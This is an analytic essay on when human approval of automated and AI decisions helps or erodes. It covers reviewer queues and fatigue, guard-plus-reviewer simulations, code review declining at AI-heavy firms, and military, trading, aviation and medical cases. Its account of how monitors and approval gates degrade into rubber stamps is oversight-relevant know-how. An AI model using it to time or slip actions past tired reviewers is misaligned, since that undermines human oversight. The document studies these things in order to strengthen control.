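Suppose the warehouse's machines need 5 minutes for their part of a cycle and the manager needs 10 minutes to review the plan. A cycle takes 15 minutes with review and 5 without, so dropping review makes the loop three times faster. If the machines' part falls to 30 seconds, a cycle takes 10.5 minutes with review and half a minute without it. Dropping review now makes the loop 21 times faster. With $M$ for the machine time and $R$ for the review time, the gain is

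$$\frac{M+R}{M}=1+\frac{R}{M}$$

A company that pays for machines that are ten times faster gains little if it keeps human review. Its cycle shrinks from 15 minutes to 10.5, which is about 1.4 times faster, and even instant machines would only cut it to 10. The steps that stay slow limit what a company can gain by speeding up the others, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

The calculation assumes that the rest of the loop can use the extra speed, which is more often true of writing and testing code than of purchasing, where the orchestrator has to wait for deliveries.

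It also assumes that plans turn out equally well without review. Suppose one plan in 20 has a fault that the manager would have caught, and each fault takes someone four hours to fix. That averages 12 minutes per plan, which is more than the review took. The loop would still run faster, but employees would spend more time in total than before.

### Waiting for the manager

An orchestrator that stops at its gate never has more than one plan waiting. Queues form when several orchestrators share a reviewer, as they would if one manager approved plans for a dozen depots. The simplest formula in queueing theory gives the average time from a plan's arrival to the manager's answer:

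$$W=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

Here $\mu$ is the number of plans the manager can review in an hour, and $\lambda$ is the number that arrive in an hour. If each review takes 10 minutes, $\mu$ is six.

| Plans arriving per hour | Share of the manager's time in use | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours |
| 5.9 | 98% | 10 hours |
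| 6 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 5 plans an hour to 5.5 adds a tenth to the work and doubles the delay.

The formula assumes that plans arrive at random, that review times vary widely around their average, and that one manager takes the plans in order at a steady pace. It also assumes that a long queue doesn't slow new arrivals. In practice, orchestrators waiting for answers would stop producing plans, so the queue would level off while the depots stood idle.

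Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the wait before a review begins:

$$W_q=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+c^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\mu}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the manager's time spent reviewing, and $c^2$ measures how much review times vary. If every review takes exactly 10 minutes, $c^2$ is zero, and the average time to an answer at five plans an hour falls from 60 minutes to 35. If plans arrive at random, the queue still grows without limit at six plans an hour.

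Researchers who study drone fleets use a related rule to estimate how many machines one person can supervise. *FleetScape* (2026) divides the average time between a drone's requests for its pilot by the time each interaction takes. By this rule, if each orchestrator needs approval once an hour and each approval takes 10 minutes, one manager can supervise six orchestrators. A company should treat six as a ceiling, because under the queue formula the average plan already takes an hour to get an answer with five.

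A busy manager also has a strong reason to skim. If plans arrive at 5.5 an hour, cutting each review from 10 minutes to 8 reduces the average time to an answer from two hours to 30 minutes. Everyone waiting for a plan would notice the faster answers, while the shorter reviews would probably go unnoticed.

### What a busy reviewer leaves out

Bartolucci and Vivo argue that skimming can be a rational response to a queue. In their model, a reviewer glances at an AI system's draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it properly only if that chance is above a threshold:

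$$\pi^{*}=\frac{\theta}{\kappa K}$$

$K$ is the loss if an error gets through, $\kappa$ is how quickly checking finds errors, and $\theta$ is the value of the reviewer's time. A longer queue raises $\theta$, because each minute spent on one draft delays every draft behind it. The threshold for reviewing a draft then rises, and the reviewer spends less time on the drafts above it.

In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's worked examples, risky drafts become more common and the queue lengthens. The chance of error above which the reviewer checks a draft rises from about 11% to 33%, so the reviewer now passes a draft with a 30% chance of error without checking it. Bartolucci and Vivo chose these numbers for illustration, but the effect doesn't depend on laziness or automation bias, so training the reviewer to be more sceptical might not remove it.

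Patent examiners provide evidence from real work. US examiners must grant a patent unless they can state a reason to refuse it, so running out of time favours approval. Certain promotions reduce the hours an examiner gets for each application. Frakes and Wasserman used these reductions in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, following individual examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012.

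As promotions cut patent examiners' time per application roughly in half, the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points, after adjusting for experience. They searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the rejections that take the most work. The extra patents were probably weaker, because their inventors succeeded less often at the European and Japanese patent offices, which spend more on each application.

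Time pressure therefore shifted the examiners' decisions towards approval instead of making them less accurate in both directions. A busy manager would probably also approve more at a gate that requires reasons only for refusals.

### When asking less catches more

A company might respond to the risk of careless approval by sending more decisions to people. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how this could backfire. An automatic guard scores each action that a coding agent proposes, allows the ones with low risk scores and sends the others to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on how many requests they have already handled:

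$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\ 1-0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell-C)\bigr)$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of requests and $C$ is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, but has a 50% chance of catching one at the 50th request and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 hand-labelled actions, 83 of which were dangerous enough to need a person's approval or a block. A dangerous action could get through if either the guard or the tired reviewer allowed it.

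| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three rows, sending every request to a person is less safe than sending about two-thirds or three-quarters of them, because the requests left out are mostly harmless and would have used up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrived.

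This was a simulation with no human participants, and its result follows from Turan's assumption that the reviewer's reliability falls with each request past capacity. The formula also omits recovery, so it fits one long session better than a job that involves reviewing a single plan each morning.

Turan acknowledges that it is optimistic to assume a fresh reviewer is perfect. Fatigue accounts for most of the reviewer's mistakes in the model, but few of those in Anthropic's experiment. Testers there refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

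The benefit of sending the reviewer fewer actions also depends on the guard being better than chance. A guard that allowed actions at random would let through the same share of dangerous actions as harmless ones. Sending everything to the reviewer would then be safest, because even the exhausted reviewer in the model catches one dangerous action in five.

In such a model, the safest setting for plans may conflict with the condition in the claim about system-level agency, because a plan that a guard allows takes effect without a person's approval. The company can avoid this conflict by having its orchestrators make fewer plans. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, and slowing the system, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers when the load exceeds it. Each of these measures slows the work or costs money, and the company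 would save that time or money by dropping review.

Adding reviewers may work only for a while. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, starts from the condition that the number of items multiplied by the review time for each must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If that load grows by a fixed percentage every year while the company adds a fixed number of reviewers, the load eventually wins. At 30% growth, a single doubling of the reviewers delays the overload by

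$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.3}\approx 2.6\ \text{years}$$

Naito recommends limiting how much work enters review at institutions that anyone can submit work to, such as patent offices and scientific journals. The preprint server arXiv did something similar in 2026, when it limited each submitter to two papers a month. A company has more control than arXiv because it decides how often its own orchestrators replan, and therefore how many plans the warehouse manager has to read.

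### Do tools turn into agents?

Competition may make it hard to keep human reviewers. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems that only advise people will lose out to systems that act. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, speeding up the AI can at most double the speed of the process. As the AI improves, the gain from replacing the person grows, until it may be worth using a replacement that is worse in many respects but faster or cheaper. Gwern adds that customers want results more than advice, just as someone using a map app would rather be at their destination than have excellent directions to it.

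Gwern also expects people to contribute less as AI improves, and gives the example of advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the program suggested. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because the person made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

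This counts against Drexler's hope that people could keep control by choosing from a menu of excellent plans. But the only goal in chess is to win, so the person has no other preference to add. The warehouse manager who picks a supplier also decides how much the company should pay to avoid depending on just one, and a better orchestrator doesn't make that preference wrong.

Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the change, but thinks "the pressure will always be there". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that the cost of automating work falls as computing improves, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time. The paper calls today's human-in-the-loop arrangement "dynamically unstable".

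Shah's reply to Ngo is that a person can check an AI adviser's work without slowing things down much. If checking does take little time and effort, that would remove most of this pressure. Gwern's view implies that a company that greatly increases its output would drop human checks, while Shah's implies that it would keep them with little added time or effort, at least where nobody needs an instant answer.

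### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that went through such an increase. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

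The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and the requests got larger. Total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
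| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the volume of pull requests tripled, the number with a human review more than doubled even though their share fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 89 had a human review and 11 had none. By the end there were 310, of which about 211 had a human review and 99 had none, a ninefold rise in the number never reviewed by a person.

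The share of reviews with comments also fell. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but they left no written evidence of it.

Queues formed, as the formula would suggest. In 2025, the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose to about 66 hours before falling. For merged pull requests that received a written human comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise. The overall figure recovered because fewer changes went through careful review. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

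The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and they found no clear sign that AI-written changes needed more bug fixes. But the revert rate misses defects that nobody has noticed and code that has become harder to maintain. If quality did hold up, the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the lost human reviews may never have caught much.

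On the whole, the study fits Gwern's argument better than Shah's. The company set a target for output and didn't call for less human review, but review declined as volume rose. Shah expected people to leave the loop where decisions need a quick response. Most code changes can wait a day, and the pressure on reviewers came from the number of decisions rather than their urgency.

Shah's main claim was about strategic decisions, though, and most pull requests aren't strategic. The study by He and colleagues didn't cover who chose which products to build, where Shah would expect people to remain. It also covered only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending on it. The study's review figures show a trend but don't prove what caused it.

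Two AI developers have responded differently to the same bottleneck. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's code output per engineer tripled in a year and that reviewers only skimmed many pull requests. Anthropic now runs an AI reviewer on nearly all pull requests, and the share that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. A person still decides whether to approve each one. This is close to Shah's idea of having other AI services help the person check. However, Anthropic sells the tool, and the figures don't measure how often a comment changed the person's decision.

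OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a team that made human review of pull requests optional. Its agents review each other's code and revise it until all the agent reviewers approve it. When no person reviews a change, people influence it only through the instructions they gave beforehand and the tests and rules they built into the process.

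## Where has human approval already given way to automation?

OpenAI's engineers stopped requiring human review because it delayed their work. Armed forces, stock markets and airlines had to decide much earlier whether to keep human approval in systems that had become faster than people, and the outcomes of those decisions are on record. They dropped approval in some cases where a person would have responded too late to help, and also in some where there was plenty of time.

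### Six seconds from the ship

In January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired a cruise missile at the American destroyer USS Gravely. The ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it about a mile away, according to Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. A missile flying at 270 metres a second covers a mile in six seconds.

On older ships, an officer chose the target and ordered the guns to fire. The U.S. Navy describes its Phalanx gun system as able to search, track, fire and check for a hit on its own, so the crew's main decision is whether to switch it on. This works well if anything approaching the ship at high speed is almost certainly hostile. But in 1991, a Phalanx on another ship fired at decoys launched by the battleship USS Missouri and hit the Missouri.

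Aegis, which defends many American warships, can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Before a fight, its operators can write rules for how the computer treats a target with a given speed, height and position. With the automatic settings on, the system can fire under those rules without a person approving each shot. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, explains that such modes exist for raids too large for people to handle, and that operators can still step in. The *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015) counted at least 30 countries with defences of this kind.

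Captains on Aegis ships have also kept the decision to fire and got it badly wrong. In 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. *Machine Failing* (2024) points out that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending. The display didn't show whether a target was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings in their heads. They had about four minutes between the aircraft's appearance and the decision to fire. In the 1970s, an engineer who had served in combat had argued unsuccessfully for adding such an indicator.

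In December 2024 the captain of USS Gettysburg mistook an American fighter for a Houthi missile and ordered it shot down. Both crew members ejected safely. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had failed and that the people on watch didn't know. Automatic firing can't explain the mistake, because the captain gave the order. But the captain depended on what the ship's systems and crew reported, and having to approve the shot didn't remove that dependence.

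### Twelve years of trusting the Patriot

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it can't fire until an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, recounts how the Army moved from semi-automatic towards automatic mode.

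Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly, and when it entered service in 1984 the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to approve each step, so crews switched to automatic. The Army was pleased with the results, kept relying on automatic mode, and cut its crews' training and experience. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of trouble, and says nobody acted on it.

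In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report from the think tank CNAS, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so an operator had to approve the shot, and did.

Commanders then added a second check by keeping the launchers on standby. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order allowed them to fire. An interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Army had put a human decision back into the process, but the person making it didn't know, or had forgotten, that the order would have this effect.

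The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, found that the Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots faced nine missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had also spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft.

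The Patriot's automation also served its intended purpose. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements against missiles successful and the ninth probably successful. But two of the system's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

CNAS makes the best case for the operators. The operators failed to prevent either shoot-down, but people noticed something was wrong and stopped the system before it could repeat the mistake across dozens of batteries. A person who accepts one bad recommendation can still refuse the next, whereas identical software would probably make the same error everywhere.

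After the second incident, the Air Force took away the Patriot crews' authority to fire without its permission. Hawley says this effectively removed the system from combat, because permission would often come too late to stop a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, so the stricter rule did no harm that time. He also reports that the Army had always claimed to keep "positive human control", which in practice could mean little more than someone sitting at the console.

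### Five seconds to think again

Stock traders used to split a large sale into pieces themselves and watch the price as they sold. On 6 May 2010, an investment firm gave the job to an algorithm. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the algorithm sold futures contracts (bets on the level of the stock market) at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Other firms' algorithms bought some of the contracts, then began selling them rapidly to one another. That raised the volume, so the first algorithm sold faster.

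The program replanned every minute, measuring the market and setting a new rate of sale, and the only human approval came before the first minute. US share prices fell by nearly 10% within minutes. Researchers still dispute how much this one sale contributed, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market that day. But CNAS notes that, according to most analyses, automated trading made the fall worse.

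An automatic pause in futures trading helped end the flash crash of May 2010. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the pause began at 2:45:28 p.m. and lasted five seconds. Buyers then returned and futures prices began to recover, although the selling algorithm kept running for several more minutes. Within weeks, regulators had approved circuit breakers for individual shares. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), a 10% swing in a share's price within five minutes stops trading in that share for five minutes.

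A circuit breaker pauses trading without requiring a decision, since trading resumes whether or not anyone has worked out what happened. In five seconds, few people can do more than notice the pause. Regulators quoted in *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010) say a pause lets participants reconsider and allows "algorithms to reset their parameters". According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought five seconds had been enough in May 2010 but might be too short after major news.

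On the morning of 1 August 2012, a faulty software update at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, made the firm's system send orders repeatedly while it handled 212 small customer orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the system made more than four million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, and that the firm lost over $460 million. Advisor.ca reports that 97 automated emails about the error went out before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, partly because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. A person had time to prevent the loss, but no step required anyone to read the warnings before trading started.

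A rule already in force required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that these controls also had to block orders that would take a firm past its limits on total credit and capital. Knight's controls were inadequate, and it paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges. Under the rule, people set the limits beforehand and software applies them at market speed, without a person having to approve each trade.

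### Orders that pilots must obey

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by telling pilots when to climb or descend. Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS as a last resort. When two aircraft converge, their TCAS units coordinate and instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller, who was handling two workstations alone while some of the centre's equipment was off for maintenance, told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the airliner's automatic collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their own TCAS instruction, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on board, many of them children. If both crews had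 followed TCAS, the aircraft would have missed each other.

International rules now explicitly require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them the opposite. On some newer airliners, the autopilot can carry out the manoeuvre itself. Pilot discretion is especially dangerous here because the two aircraft's systems have already coordinated their manoeuvres, so if one crew refuses, the other carries out only half of the plan.

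Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have had a system that takes control at the last moment before the aircraft would hit the ground, rolls it upright, pulls up and hands control back. The pilot can override it. Older systems only warned pilots, which didn't help a pilot who had passed out. The new system has saved more than ten pilots, including a student who lost consciousness during a steep turn in 2016.

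These cases suggest that a system can remain a tool even if nobody approves each action. The F-16 system acts without permission, but it doesn't choose where the aircraft goes next, and practically every pilot shares its one aim. The warehouse orchestrator also has one aim, but people at the company disagree about what it should give up to keep stock-outs low.

### Updates that nobody tests

People in computer security agree much less about when software should act without asking. An administrator used to test an update before installing it across a company, and an analyst decided whether to disconnect an infected computer. Security software now often disconnects the computer before an analyst reviews the case. Many updates also install automatically, because attackers can study a published fix and use the flaw against anyone who hasn't installed it.

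In July 2024, for example, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' machines and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Many customers had chosen to delay new versions of the program, but those settings didn't cover this kind of update. As with the circuit breakers, people put a delay back in after the accident. CrowdStrike began releasing such updates in stages and let customers decide when to take them.

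The pressure to remove delays has grown since. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, published by Krebs on Security in October 2026, reports that the company fixed more flaws that month than in any earlier full year. An administrator who spent ten minutes reading about each flaw would need about 233 hours. The fixes arrive in bundles, so the administrator approves hundreds of changes with one decision or lets the software install them automatically.

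People still make some of the largest decisions themselves. When word leaked in October 2026 of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Software maintainers also still mostly approve fixes themselves, and this has become a bottleneck. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that a review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI had counted 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. The list may lag behind actual repairs, but AI clearly finds flaws much faster than people accept fixes.

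### A hundred patients with acne

Acne treatment is rarely urgent, but in October 2026 a pilot in Utah began letting an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample.

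The organisers therefore planned from the start to replace approval with lighter supervision once the system had handled enough patients. They treat approval as a test of the system, which is a reasonable way to find common mistakes but a poor way to find rare ones. If the system made a serious error for one patient in 1,000, the chance of at least one such error would be about 10% among the first 100 patients and about 39% among the first 500. A physician would also have to recognise the error for the test to reveal it.

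The consequences of a mistake are fairly small here, because the system can only prescribe drugs from a list that people chose, and the list is the same for the 501st patient as for the first. The pilot is too recent to have much of a safety record, but it already shows that an organisation may drop approval even where a patient could easily wait a day. The reason is presumably the cost of a physician's time, just as the warehouse would save the cost of its manager's time by dropping the manager.

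### Why people kept the launch decision

Only the president can order an American nuclear launch, though this decision should have been among the first to lose human approval if lack of time were enough to remove it. A missile fired from another continent arrives in about half an hour, and the president might have ten minutes or less to respond once officers have confirmed the warning. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

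In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes how Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system to retaliate if an attack killed the country's leaders. The system they built still required officers in a bunker to take the last step.

People are kept in launch decisions partly because no one can reverse a mistaken launch. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five, and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He was right, as the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. CNAS cautions that nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack. Petrov succeeded where the Patriot operators failed partly because his reason for doubting the warning didn't depend on the warning system.

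Responding quickly to a nuclear strike is also less valuable than it seems, because submarines at sea would survive a first strike and could retaliate hours or days later. A warship that waits for approval to fire its Phalanx, by contrast, may be hit before the approval comes. And because the decision to launch nuclear weapons almost never arises, keeping a person in charge of it doesn't slow down routine work or create the kind of queue that wore down code reviewers.

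Some military leaders have rejected a weapon because they wanted to keep human control. A small American missile could search 62 square miles for launchers and attack any it found. It passed its tests, but defence officials never put it into service because they feared it would hit the wrong target. A radio link would have let a person check the target, but it would have added cost and given enemies something to attack.

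### When tactics settle the strategy

Drexler expected competition to favour machines for fast tactical decisions and people for slower strategic ones. This has held up fairly well. Machines took over close-in defence and high-speed trading, while people kept control of nuclear launch even with only minutes to decide. But this division of decisions also has to protect human direction, and it has done that less well.

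Some actions that seem tactical turn out to have strategic consequences. CNAS gives the example of an armed drone that patrols a disputed border during a crisis and can attack without human approval. Its commander might regard the patrol as routine, but one shot could start a war. *Foreign Policy* noted in 2018 that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that stock markets use to stop a crash. The Vincennes captain's decision affected American relations with Iran for decades, though he was not reviewing policy towards Iran in the four minutes he had.

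Small actions can also add up to a change in strategy, even when people make every decision labelled strategic. When Knight stopped its system, it held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. No single trade was large enough to need a director's approval, but together the trades put the firm's survival in doubt, and within days it needed outside investors to rescue it. The system was malfunctioning, not pursuing a goal, so this isn't an example of system-level agency.

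The Patriot's history shows a different weakness, because people had time to make the most important decision and still made it badly. The Army had 12 years to consider how far to rely on automatic mode, a written warning from an expert, and no enemy forcing a quick answer. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, argues that operators trust autonomy too much in the same conditions that make it most useful in war. An army that looks only at the successes will probably keep delegating more to automation.

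Whether Drexler's line protects the warehouse depends on how much can change between strategic reviews. Suppose each order moves 1% of the company's seal purchases to the second supplier, and a director reviews suppliers once a month. With one order a day, the director finds that about a fifth of the purchases have moved and can still easily reverse the change. With four orders an hour, the second supplier has 60% of the purchases after 15 hours of trading, and the director learns of it weeks later. A limit on the supplier's total share, like the limits in the trading rule that Knight broke, would stop the orders at the same share in both cases.

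## What would count as meaningful human control?

A company can control purchases that nobody approves individually by limiting one supplier's share, and a manager who approves every purchase may still have very little control. Campaigners, diplomats and philosophers have spent more than a decade trying to define this difference between approval and control for weapons. The standard they discuss most is "meaningful human control", which requires more than a person formally taking part in a decision.

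The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that works on weapons law. In 2013 the British government was promising to keep its weapons under human control, and Article 36 asked what that would involve. Its papers that year called for meaningful human control over every individual attack. A person would have to start the attack deliberately, and the people responsible would need enough information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects, and would be accountable for the outcome. In 2014 the group added that pressing a fire button in response to a computer's signal, without understanding the situation, isn't control in any substantive sense.

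The American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre warned in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) against asking more of autonomous weapons than of ordinary ones. Soldiers have always fired at targets they couldn't see well, and a very strict standard of control would outlaw weapons that few people object to. Horowitz and Scharre proposed that operators make informed, conscious decisions and know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful. They also required proper design, testing and training, so in their view people exercise some of the control long before anyone fires.

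### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gave the term its best-known philosophical definition. The paper builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control what they do if their way of deciding responds to reasons and is their own. It applies this theory to whole systems of people and machines, and arrives at two conditions for meaningful human control.

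The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. If the spare-parts company has a good reason to stop buying from a supplier, its purchases should change.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others can fairly hold them responsible for those effects. They don't have to be present when the system acts, so a director who sets the orchestrator's limits in January could satisfy the condition for an order in June.

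Neither condition mentions an approval gate. Tracking is close to the test of whether purchases would change if the manager's judgement changed, but it also requires the manager's reasons to be the right ones. If the manager steers orders to a cousin's firm, purchases depend heavily on the manager's judgement but don't respond to any reason the company or its customers would accept.

People's reasons can also conflict. *Meaningful Human Control as Reason-Responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2020) ranks reasons by how close they are to a system's behaviour. A driver's intention to overtake is close to what the car does next, while society's wish for safe roads is further away. In the warehouse, the manager's view of Tuesday's plan is a closer reason than the directors' policy on suppliers, and a system could respond well to one while ignoring the other.

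### Twenty seconds for each target

Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, describes human approval that may have been only a formality. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about an AI system called Lavender, which they said had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said that early in the war, the army checked a sample of Lavender's lists, found about 90% of it correct, and then let officers adopt the lists. According to the interviews, officers often spent around 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man, and one officer said he had added nothing except a stamp of approval.

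If one in ten people on the list were there by mistake, an officer who approved 50 names in a day would on average approve five people who should not be on it. Checking that each person was a man would not catch any man the system had wrongly marked.

The Israeli army rejected this account, saying that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would meet the requirements of international law and army rules. Some officers could have ignored this requirement, so its existence alone doesn't refute what the officers said. But Abraham's account depends on anonymous sources, and outsiders can't compare it with the army's records.

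If the officers were right, the system failed the tracking condition, because a strong reason not to attack a particular man, such as his being a civilian, had little chance of stopping the strike. Whether it met the tracing condition is less clear. An officer with 20 seconds couldn't have understood how Lavender had chosen a name, but the commanders who accepted the sample knew roughly how often it was wrong, so responsibility might trace to them. That would give investigators someone to question, but it wouldn't have made the officers' approvals more effective.

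### Why Washington prefers "judgment"

The US Department of Defense avoids the term "meaningful human control". Its directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States argued that no single level suits every weapon and situation, and that what matters is whether the weapon does what its commander intends. More manual control can make that less likely, as when a person steers a missile less accurately than its software would.

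This partly resembles tracking, since a missile that reliably hits what its commander chose is responding to a human reason. But the directive doesn't specify what level is appropriate, which leaves much of that decision to the department that wants to use the weapon. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* also requires the system to respond to moral reasons, and a commander's intentions may be immoral.

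States disagree partly over whether existing law is enough. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. At the meeting, Russia's delegate accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law of war, but wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. The delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could even reduce harm. Austria's delegate replied that humans must always remain in control and warned that differing national interpretations could undermine the law.

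Countries also have different things to lose. A country with automatic missile defences, such as the Patriot, has reason to resist a rule requiring a person to approve every shot. Countries developing new autonomous weapons want to avoid limits on their future choices, while a country without such weapons gives up much less by supporting a ban.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on a draft that could become the basis for rules on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

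The wording on human control became weaker between November 2024 and December 2025. According to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 draft contained a ban on using such weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025) replaced this with a statement that judgement and control are "needed" to comply with international law, and listed measures that states "should" take. These included limiting the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon could carry out by itself, preventing the system from making major changes to its mission without a person, and ensuring that people could deactivate it in time. The list didn't include a person's approval of each target.

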